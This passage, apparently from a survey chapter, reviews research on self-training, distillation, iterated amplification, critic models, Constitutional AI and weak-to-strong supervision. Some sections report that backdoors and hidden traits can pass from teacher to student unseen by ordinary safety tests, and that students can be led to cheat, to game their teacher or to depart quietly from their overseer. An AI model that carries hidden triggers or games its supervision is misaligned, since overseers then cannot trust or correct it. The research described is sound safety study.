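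Further rounds soon brought little or no improvement. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0 per cent after the second round and 41.9 after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3 per cent, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than collecting more data at once. On APPS, which had less than a third as many problems, accuracy fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising for both datasets, which suggests overfitting.

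The smaller PaLM 2 model still learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger one could solve more of the training problems.

### Self-training in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the loop is still in use. Reinforcement learning on checked answers is a continuous version of it. The model trains on each batch of attempts and uses its updated weights to generate the next, rather than generating a full dataset before retraining.

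In the Qwen3 comparison in the previous section, on-policy distillation from a stronger model gave better results than this kind of training and used a tenth of the GPU time. Self-training is therefore most valuable for the strongest models, which have no better model to copy. A developer can then distil them into smaller models.

Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, reports that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence less reliable. A likely reason is that the filter removes every failed attempt. A model that fails on 80 per cent of its attempts at a question trains only on the successes, and nothing in them teaches it to express doubt.

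### What can a model gain without a verifier?

A model without an answer key or other outside check can't gain new information about the right answers, because of the data processing inequality. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) explains how it can still improve through what the paper calls sharpening, in which training makes the model more likely to give the responses it already scores highest. The paper's theory uses the simplest score, the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

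Computing the probability that a model assigns to a given response is easy, but finding the response with the highest probability can be very hard. Suppose a model starts its response with "First" 60 per cent of the time and "Let" 40 per cent of the time. After "First" it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.06. After "Let" it continues in the same way nine times in ten, so that response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with "First" and misses the most likely response. Sampling a few complete responses and comparing their probabilities would soon find it. If training on responses selected this way raises its probability above 0.5, greedy decoding will certainly find it too.

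The cost depends on how often the model already produces its top-rated response. Huang and colleagues define coverage as

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the top-rated response).

If M is the number of models that training could produce, fine-tuning on the best of many samples needs a total number of responses proportional to

C × ln M / ε²,

ignoring smaller factors. Here ε is the share of questions on which the trained model may still fail to favour the top-rated response. Halving ε takes four times as many responses, because the method needs twice as many questions and twice as many responses to each. Choosing the number of responses separately for each question reduces the dependence to 1/ε.

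A few difficult questions can account for most of the sampling required. If the top-rated response has a probability of 0.5 on half the questions and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that samples the same number of responses to every question and uses only their probabilities can do much better than the formula with ε². Reinforcement learning that seeks out unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C for some families of models, but it needs further assumptions, including that the top-rated response has a clear lead over the others.

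These results concern the response that the model rates most highly, which may be wrong. In experiments with several models and tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses was always more accurate than sampling one at random, and often more accurate than greedy decoding. Training on the chosen responses raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19 per cent on MATH relative to greedy decoding before training, but by only 2 per cent on GSM8K. The researchers had picked promising combinations of model and task and reported the best point in each run, so typical gains are probably smaller. Another problem is that short responses tend to have higher probabilities, so with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K the method favoured answers with too little reasoning.

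A model can also learn from a vote among its own answers, by sampling many responses to a question and training on the most common final answer. In the same experiments, choosing answers by vote generally improved accuracy more than choosing by probability. But training on the winner strengthens whichever answer is already most common. Suppose a model is right 20 per cent of the time on each of two questions. On the first, no wrong answer appears more than 5 per cent of the time, so a vote over many samples picks the right answer. On the second, one wrong answer appears 30 per cent of the time and wins the vote. After training, the model is equally confident on both questions, but it is almost always right on the first and almost always wrong on the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 20 to about 50 per cent.

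### Is judging easier than answering?

Instead of counting votes, one can ask the model to judge each response. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this could help with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the responses the judge keeps − accuracy of all responses.

With the imperfect verifier in the opening example, the gap would be 71 − 20, or 51 percentage points. Measuring the gap before retraining separates the value of the judgements from other effects of fine-tuning, such as learning the answer format a test requires.

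Song and colleagues had models write 128 responses to each question and judge them. The table shows results for Qwen2 models on trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy is in per cent and the gap is in percentage points.

| Model's parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
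| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

On trivia, a model gains almost nothing from judging its own answers, because if it doesn't know a fact, it can't recognise it either. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but the smaller models still couldn't check one reliably. The largest model could, and keeping only the solutions it approved would almost triple its accuracy.

With nearly every judging method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems. With some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones can probably judge a wider range of answers. Combining different methods also helped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, two methods had gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and 7.7 points when a response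 had to pass both.

Repeated rounds gave little further benefit. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. By then, the judge had removed most of the errors it could detect, and training had made the responses less varied, which a later section covers.

### Training on one's own predictions

A model can improve without sampling several answers or judging them. In self-distillation, a new model of the same design trains on the old model's predictions for the same inputs. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) shows that this can act as regularisation, which favours simpler solutions to avoid fitting noise.

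They study a kind of regression in which the training labels can be split into separate patterns. Each round of training multiplies the strength of a pattern by

d / (c + d),

where d measures how easily the model fits that pattern and c sets the strength of the regularisation. Take c = 1, with an easy pattern at d = 9 and a difficult one at d = 0.25. The first round of training keeps 90 per cent of the easy pattern and 20 per cent of the difficult one. After a second round, on the first model's predictions, 81 per cent and 4 per cent remain. If the difficult pattern is mostly noise, the second model will make better predictions on new inputs.

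But every further round also weakens the easy pattern. After ten rounds, only 35 per cent of it is left, and the model underfits. In Mobahi and colleagues' setting, the decline tends to accelerate because each round allows the same amount of error. As the targets shrink, that amount becomes a larger share of them, so the regularisation gets stronger. Eventually a model that predicts zero everywhere is within the allowed error, and the solution collapses.

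The original labels can prevent this. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) studies linear regression with the targets

new label = ξ × prediction + (1 − ξ) × original label.

The expected error never rises if every round uses the best ξ, according to *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026). When labels are noisy, the best ξ can exceed 1, which gives the original label a negative weight. For example, if the model predicts 0.6 where the noisy label is 1, a ξ of 1.2 gives a target of 0.52, which is further from the label than the prediction was. This can cancel some of the noise that the first model learned. These guarantees apply to regression, and there is no equivalent proof for language models.

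### New ability or easier access to old ability?

One way to tell these apart is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it can already solve a problem once in 50 attempts, training that makes it succeed every time has mostly made an existing ability easier to use. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all their models gave at least one right answer in 50 attempts on most questions. But random guessing would do the same on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so the result is stronger evidence of ability on mathematics problems.

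Training raised the chance of success for Singh and colleagues' largest model at every number of attempts they tested, usually most when the model had only one. In Song and colleagues' experiments, where the model judged its own answers, training raised the chance of success within a few attempts but lowered it when the model had many, probably because the model had rejected rare correct answers. Singh and colleagues may have seen no such loss because they used an answer key, which doesn't rule out correct answers for being rare.

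Self-training can also produce abilities that the original model almost entirely lacked. GPT-J solved fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit additions before Zelikman and colleagues trained it. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5 per cent of additions with up to five digits. Without hints, it became good at each length only after it had mastered the one before. AlphaGo Zero also started with random moves and reached superhuman play.

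In both cases, easier problems led to harder ones, and a reliable check was available at every stage. A solution with a probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts to find on average, but only ten if learning easier problems raises the probability to one in ten. Many tasks have no such progression from easier to harder problems. On GSM8K, after more than 30 rounds, Zelikman and colleagues' model had usable reasoning for only 28.7 per cent of the training problems.

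## When does copying an assisted human beat copying the human directly?

Many questions have no answer key or other outside check for self-training to rely on. For example, when a city chooses between two transit system designs, no one knows which is better, and it takes years to find out how well a design works. A student model could copy an expert's opinion, but its advice would then rarely be better than the expert's.

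*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for questions like this. The student learns to copy an expert who is assisted by copies of the student. One copy might estimate what each design would cost to build, while another works out which passengers it would serve badly. The expert then weighs their answers and chooses a design. That choice involves value judgements, such as how much to spend now to save money later, which the student should learn along with the facts.

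### How the training works

The method uses two models. The student, X, learns to answer questions. The other model, called the human predictor, learns to do the expert's part of the work. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The expert receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert answers the original question. A program records every step.
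2. The human predictor trains on these records. It learns which subquestion the expert would ask next and how the expert would combine the answers.
3. The human predictor takes the expert's place and answers many new questions with the help of copies of X.
4. X trains to give the same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so the expert can answer only questions that need no help. Once X learns to answer those, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns as well. X's answers keep changing as it improves, so the human predictor needs new records from the expert throughout training. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with separate rounds, in which each new system learns from answers that a person produced with help from the previous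 one.

The human predictor saves human samples because it only has to choose the next subquestion or combine answers it already has. It should therefore need far fewer examples than a student that copies complete solutions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) mentions that the student can also save the expert's time by taking the expert's place whenever it is confident.

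Hubinger notes that a perfect student with unlimited data would end up giving the answers of an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Researchers disagree about how close an imperfect student would come (see the next section).

### An example: repeated halving

One of the test tasks uses a permutation, a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range and uses every number once. If the table sends 5 to 17 and 17 to 40, applying it twice to 5 gives 40. The task is to find the result of applying the table k times, for any k from 2 to 63. If σᵏ(x) is the result of applying it k times to x, the rule for splitting the question is

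σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To apply the table 21 times to 5, the expert asks one copy of X for the result of applying it 10 times to 5. Suppose the answer is 41. The expert then asks another copy for the result of applying the table 10 times to 41 and gets 12. Finally, the expert looks up 12 in the table and gets 30. X trains on the original question with 30 as the answer. Unlike a reasoning trace, this training example doesn't include the intermediate results 41 and 12.

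Halving a question repeatedly until only single look-ups remain saves no work. Applying the table 63 times this way still takes 63 look-ups, as many as going one step at a time. But during training the expert splits each question only once, because X has already learned to answer the halves directly. X may also learn a method that doesn't involve halving.

### Thousands of splits or millions of answers

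Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers. A short hand-written program played the expert.

| Task | Question | Queries to the expert program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | What is the result of applying a table up to 63 times? | 7,000 |
| Expressions | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
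| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Connected groups | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | 24,000 |

To learn the tasks, ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification instead used the queries in the table, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The extra computation produced the answers that X trained on. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and the human predictor, but X then trained on it about ten times, so producing an answer took about as much computation as training on it.

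The two counts measure different kinds of sample: a query shows how to split a question and combine the parts, while a correct answer is a finished solution. X also needed at least as many training steps as before, but the two models produced the answers it trained on. Correct answers to the permutation questions weren't scarce, because the halving rule can generate any number of them. The saving would matter only where experts can easily split questions but can't supply millions of answers.

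The expert was a program, so the experiment also doesn't show whether people can split real questions usefully, or whether a model can learn to split them as people do. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to take far more queries, since predicting a person's decisions might require a good language model.

### Conditions for an advantage

An assisted expert spends less time than an unassisted one if

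splits needed × time per split < answers needed × time per answer.

For amplification to help, splitting a question into subquestions has to be easier to learn than answering it, or at least much quicker for the expert to demonstrate. In the experiment, ordinary training needed at least 400 times as many answers as amplification needed queries. With real experts and the same counts, amplification would save time as long as a split took less than 400 times as long as an answer.

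The assisted answer also has to be better than the one X would give alone, or X can't learn anything from it. Suppose a question has two parts, X gets each part right 98 per cent of the time, and the expert combines them correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the assisted answer is right about 95 per cent of the time. Training on these answers would help X if it got the whole question right 60 per cent of the time alone, but would hold it back if it already did so 97 per cent of the time. The improvement can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies working together would still provide a useful training signal if they did only 10 per cent better than one. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting in their experiment, and a later section covers whether such errors build up.

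X also has to practise the subquestions, not just the questions people care about. For the permutation questions, the researchers gave equal shares to five ranges of k, the number of applications: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, only 3 per cent of the questions would have involved two or three applications, and the answers to all the others depend on these. In practice, someone would have to design this mix, perhaps without knowing what the experts will ask.

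Some tasks may not meet these conditions. Hubinger expects imitation to be efficient enough for tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control. Some problems may also require an insight that people can't reach by answering smaller questions.

### Summarising books in stages

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested part of the idea with real people. A program divided each book into about 200 passages. GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries for individual steps or chose the better of two, and a single model trained on all this feedback. Above the lowest level, the people giving feedback worked from the model's summaries and didn't need to read the book.

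This saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, while a summary at a single step took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time people spent on the roughly 100,000 labels, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. But the team didn't train a model on whole-book summaries, so it isn't clear how much better a student the 100,000 labels produced.

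The test used 40 popular books that the models hadn't seen in training. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human-written summaries did, but its average score was well below the human average.

Adding labels from the higher levels didn't clearly help. A model trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first summary of summaries, did about as well as models trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

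Splitting a book also removes context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The model, which saw only that passage, summarised this as a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter shows it is an invitation to dance.

Wu and colleagues also left out distillation. They never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step, because it would have had to read very long texts. Their results support the claim that models can help people supervise a long task, but the project didn't test whether a student can then learn to do the whole task directly.

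They also found that, for summaries of single passages, a model with 6 billion parameters did clearly better when trained on 10,000 human-written examples and 10,000 human comparisons than on 20,000 human-written examples. Writing an example took about 6.5 minutes and making a comparison about 1.8, so the mixed set took roughly 1,400 hours of work, compared with 2,200 for the examples alone.

### Help with finding mistakes

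People can miss flaws in an answer, even though judging it may be quicker than writing one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of short summaries, then asked people to find as many flaws in the summaries as they could. People who saw up to eight of the model's critiques reported about 50 per cent more flaws than people without help, in roughly the same time. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, people with critiques found it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without. The share of reported flaws that were valid was similar, at 71 per cent with critiques and 73 per cent without.

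The researchers therefore learned more from each review for about the same effort, but training the critic took a lot of human work. For these summaries alone, the training set contained about 15,000 human-written critiques and 42,000 human judgements of whether a model's critique was helpful. That work is worthwhile only if the critic then helps with many further reviews.

The critic had no clear effect when people chose the better of two answers. Critiques written by people did improve accuracy on that task, so the model's critiques were probably not yet good enough. The researchers also found signs that models could recognise flaws they didn't mention in their critiques.

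McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same approach on code with a stronger critic, CriticGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some received the critic's comments in advance and could keep, edit or delete them. Other reviewers then compared the results without knowing who had written them. They preferred an assisted person's review to an unassisted person's 60.4 per cent of the time, and the critic's own review to an unassisted person's 62.8 per cent of the time. By this measure, the assisted people did not improve on the critic's reviews, although they did remove some of the bugs that the critic had invented.

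CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave a similarly low rating to only 6 per cent of answers that had been rated flawless. Part of this difference comes from CriticGPT selecting which answers people review again, which is useful in itself.

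On difficult competition problems, the critic made no significant difference. People had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and they couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues suggest that finding such convincing wrong programs had taken many attempts, while the critic had only one to find the bug.

The researchers didn't train a model on the assisted reviews, because a full comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent new biases, which might make the model worse.

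### Written principles instead of individual judgements

People can also write a set of rules once and have a model apply them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive.

In the first stage, a helpful model answers a request such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. They train another model on the requests and rewritten answers, without the principle or the criticism.

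This is close to context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had been given an instruction, even when it hasn't. Bai and colleagues had used it in earlier work but left it out here because the reinforcement learning that followed improved the model much more.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each request. A feedback model takes both answers and one of 16 principles, and estimates the probability that each answer is the less harmful. A preference model learns to predict these probabilities and provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

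| Data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests designed to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons of how helpful two answers are | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons of how harmful two answers are | 0 | 182,831 |

The 16 principles and a few worked examples replaced all human judgements of harm, but the method still used more than 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness.

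Human raters found the assistants trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human judgements of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. But the human judgements came from an earlier project, whose instructions probably led people to favour evasive answers, while the raters of the finished assistants were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions. Written principles are also easier to change than a set of human judgements. When the assistant became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles, which was much less work than collecting tens of thousands of new judgements.

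Training on the feedback model's probabilities also worked much better than training on its single choices. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and limiting them to the range from 40 to 60 per cent gave better results. This agrees with the evidence that overconfident teachers make worse soft labels.

Other parts of the design contributed less. Using more principles didn't make the rewritten answers measurably less harmful, and asking for a criticism before the rewrite made a noticeable difference only for smaller models.

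The feedback model does much the same job as a human predictor, except that it never trained on records of people applying these principles. Nothing in its training ensures that it applies a principle as intended. After too much reinforcement learning against the preference model, the assistant became overly harsh and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many of its answers.

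### When the model is already better than the person

An assisted person can perform better than an unassisted one but no better than the model that helps them. A student could then copy the model directly, without human samples. Work from 2025 and 2026 therefore compares assisted people with the model alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) followed up a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a model did better on exam questions and reading comprehension than either people or the model alone. Its two studies used topics on which participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. Neither study found an overall advantage for the forms of assistance it tested, even though the second recruited more committed participants and gave them unrestricted internet access to check the model's claims.

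According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people and models can do better together only if they make different mistakes and there is a way to exploit the difference. One way is to use the model's answer when it is confident and ask a person when it isn't. Suppose a model is confident about 80 per cent of questions and gets 95 per cent of those right, but only 55 per cent of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 87 per cent. If people would get 75 per cent of the remaining questions right, asking them instead raises overall accuracy to 91 per cent. A student can then train on better labels than either source could supply alone, and needs human answers for only a fifth of the questions.

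*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found this pattern in fact-checking. The AI was more accurate than people when it was confident and less accurate when it wasn't, so using its answers when it was confident and people's answers otherwise beat either alone. Showing people the evidence the AI had found improved their judgements, but showing them its verdict and explanation made them rely on it too much.

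*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the same kind of combination on a wider range of tasks, and the benefit was much smaller, with accuracy only 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI's alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 points. On tasks like these, a student would learn almost as much from the AI's answers alone as from the combined answers.

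These tests all used questions with known answers, which makes accuracy measurable but leaves out questions like the choice between two transit designs, where the right answer depends partly on what people value. Knowing more facts doesn't let a model replace human judgement on such questions, so an assisted person may still be the better teacher there.

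## How faithfully does the student inherit the overseer's judgement?

When the right answer depends on what people value, there is no answer key to check the student against. The aim is for the student to judge as the overseer would. Fidelity is how closely a student's behaviour matches its teacher's. A student can have low fidelity even when its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, is high.

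### Accurate students that don't copy their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures fidelity as the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer. In an easy case, a small teacher network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits reached an accuracy of about 85 per cent, then labelled hundreds of thousands of images for a student of the same design. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99 per cent of test images and was no more accurate, so it had copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes.

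With deeper networks and the photographs in CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80 per cent even though teacher and student again had the same design. Students trained on less data were more accurate than their teacher, which is possible only if they sometimes disagree with it. More data brought them closer to the teacher but made them less accurate. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the highest agreement Stanton and colleagues reached was 86 per cent.

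Even that figure overstates how much the student copied, because accurate models agree anyway. If one model is right 95 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent, they must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs. As a control, the researchers trained students on a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

A student of the same design as its teacher could match it exactly by having the same weights, so the low fidelity isn't because of the student's size. Training failed to find such weights. In one test, student and teacher agreed on only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes and 83 per cent after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100 per cent only when the student's starting weights were more than a quarter of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones.

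Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar separation in student language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smallest student's mathematics results by about 10 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But the students that did better did not agree significantly more with their teachers on any of 14 tests of mathematics and common sense, and their written reasoning was no more like the teacher's. A student can therefore learn to give good answers without learning how its teacher arrives at them, and the two may then differ on unfamiliar questions.

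### What an average leaves out

Suppose an overseer and a student each decide whether to allow the same million actions, and they agree on 99.9 per cent of them, leaving 1,000 disagreements. Suppose also that 2,000 of the actions are dangerous and the overseer blocks them all. The student allows about two dangerous actions if the disagreements are spread evenly across the million, but 1,000 if they all fall among the dangerous ones.

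The usual measurements would barely detect the worse case. If the student gives "block" a probability of 0.5 on the dangerous actions and otherwise matches the overseer exactly, the average KL divergence is 0.002 bits. A random check of 500 decisions would have a 61 per cent chance of finding no difference.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The student learned the backdoor but also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The researchers had put the trigger in the training prompts, so the result doesn't show that backdoors arise by accident.

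### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on a teacher's text also passes on habits that no one meant to teach. In one harmless example, *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students take on their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns, such as typical sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal, then fine-tuned a student on the lists. The student came to prefer the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

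Their explanation relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Let d be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. When both models continue a list of numbers, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

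d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. So learning to imitate the numbers pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, and the preference can come along. The argument covers only small steps from a shared starting point, and it doesn't predict how strong the student's preference will be.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many runs gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those runs alone.

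| What teacher and student have in common | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
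| OLMo: neither starting weights nor pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually tiny without one. The largest increase between Pythia models that shared neither property was nevertheless 61.1 points.

This seems to conflict with another result from Stanton and colleagues. In their image experiments, students that started from the teacher's initial weights agreed with it on 77.1 per cent of test images, compared with 77.2 per cent for students that started from different weights. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a student that shares its teacher's initial weights may inherit a particular trait much more strongly without agreeing with the teacher more often overall.

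On-policy distillation can transmit preferences too. Tang and colleagues had students continue passages of ordinary web text, removed any continuations that mentioned the preferred animal, and trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for the rest. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90 per cent of the effect of using 20,000. By contrast, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that existing demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. So the richer signal that makes distillation sample-efficient also transmits unwanted traits with fewer examples.

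Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities cover every possible next token, including names of animals that never appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 such tokens from the training loss, the effect shrank sharply but didn't disappear. So filtering the text alone isn't enough when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

More serious traits can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned to count letters with 59.8 per cent accuracy from data that had nothing to do with counting. In a test with a backdoor, students trained only on numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of episodes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each with a single score from a judge model. The student still picked up the judge's hidden trait, although the trait affected the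 scores at most a tenth as much as the qualities any judge would reward. This matters for methods that replace human feedback with a model's.

But the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it, and reports that its strength varies greatly between animals. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect and the OLMo students kept 5 to 36 per cent. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) produced a preference without any teacher by leaving selected numbers out of the training loss. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random starts.

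A human overseer's private quirks probably don't pass to a student this way, because a person shares no weights with it. But in self-distillation the teacher is a copy of the student, and in iterated amplification copies of the student help produce the answers. Both methods are therefore close to the conditions in which hidden traits spread most easily.

### Getting closer to the teacher but further from the truth

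A teacher only approximates the behaviour it is meant to represent, so a student can learn the teacher's flaws instead of the task. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "teacher hacking" for cases where a student keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving further from that intended behaviour.

Detecting this requires knowing the intended behaviour exactly, so the researchers replaced the human expert with a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they called the oracle. In the main experiment, the oracle summarised 25,000 news articles, and a teacher with 800 million parameters learned from these summaries. A student with 250 million parameters also trained on the oracle's summaries first, then on the teacher's summaries of 200,000 articles.

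Over 50 passes of training on the same 200,000 summaries, the student first moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle, then kept approaching the teacher while moving away from the oracle. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because the researchers measured both distances on articles the student hadn't trained on.

The choice of data made a large difference:

- Fresh summaries on every pass, written by either the teacher or the student, prevented teacher hacking.
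- Stopping after one to three passes also prevented it.
- Two or three teacher summaries per article reduced it.
- Using a fifth of the articles, with five summaries of each, made it worse.

In the last case, the student got about as close to the teacher as before, so comparing the two models would not have revealed the problem. But there was a warning sign when the distance to the teacher was plotted on logarithmic scales. The distance fell along a straight line with fresh data, while with fixed data it departed from that line when teacher hacking began.

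Most developers make far fewer than 50 passes, so this kind of teacher hacking is probably easy to avoid. But fresh data doesn't correct the teacher's own errors, and a student that matched its teacher perfectly would inherit all of them.

### Students that correct their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which a weak model labels data for a stronger one. This is an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

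(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70, and the same student trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap. Strong students consistently outperformed their weak supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. This required an extra term in the loss that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers even when they differed from the labels.

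A student is more likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes if they are easy to learn. If a supervisor gets 80 per cent of answers right and makes its mistakes at random, the student can't predict them, so with enough examples it learns the correct rule and could reach 100 per cent. Another supervisor might also get 80 per cent right but always be wrong about one recognisable type of question, which makes up the other fifth. A student that learns to predict this supervisor's answers will get those questions wrong too, unless it could already answer them correctly and training preserves that ability.

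People's errors are often predictable. If reviewers tend to trust confident answers, for example, a student can easily learn to trust them too. The handwritten-digit results also show that a student with enough labels may copy nearly all its teacher's mistakes.

Measuring the recovered gap also requires correct answers, which researchers have in experiments but not on the questions where they most need help. Without those answers, they can't easily tell whether a student has corrected its overseer or ignored it. If the student is supposed to learn what someone values, departing from that person's judgement may itself be a mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents already work on improving this measure. They warn that future agents may also design such measures, in which case a hidden flaw in one would affect all the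 research that relies on it.

### How exact does a copy have to be?

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated whether iterated amplification could keep a powerful system safe. Yudkowsky is a researcher who regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, and Christiano is one of the method's inventors.

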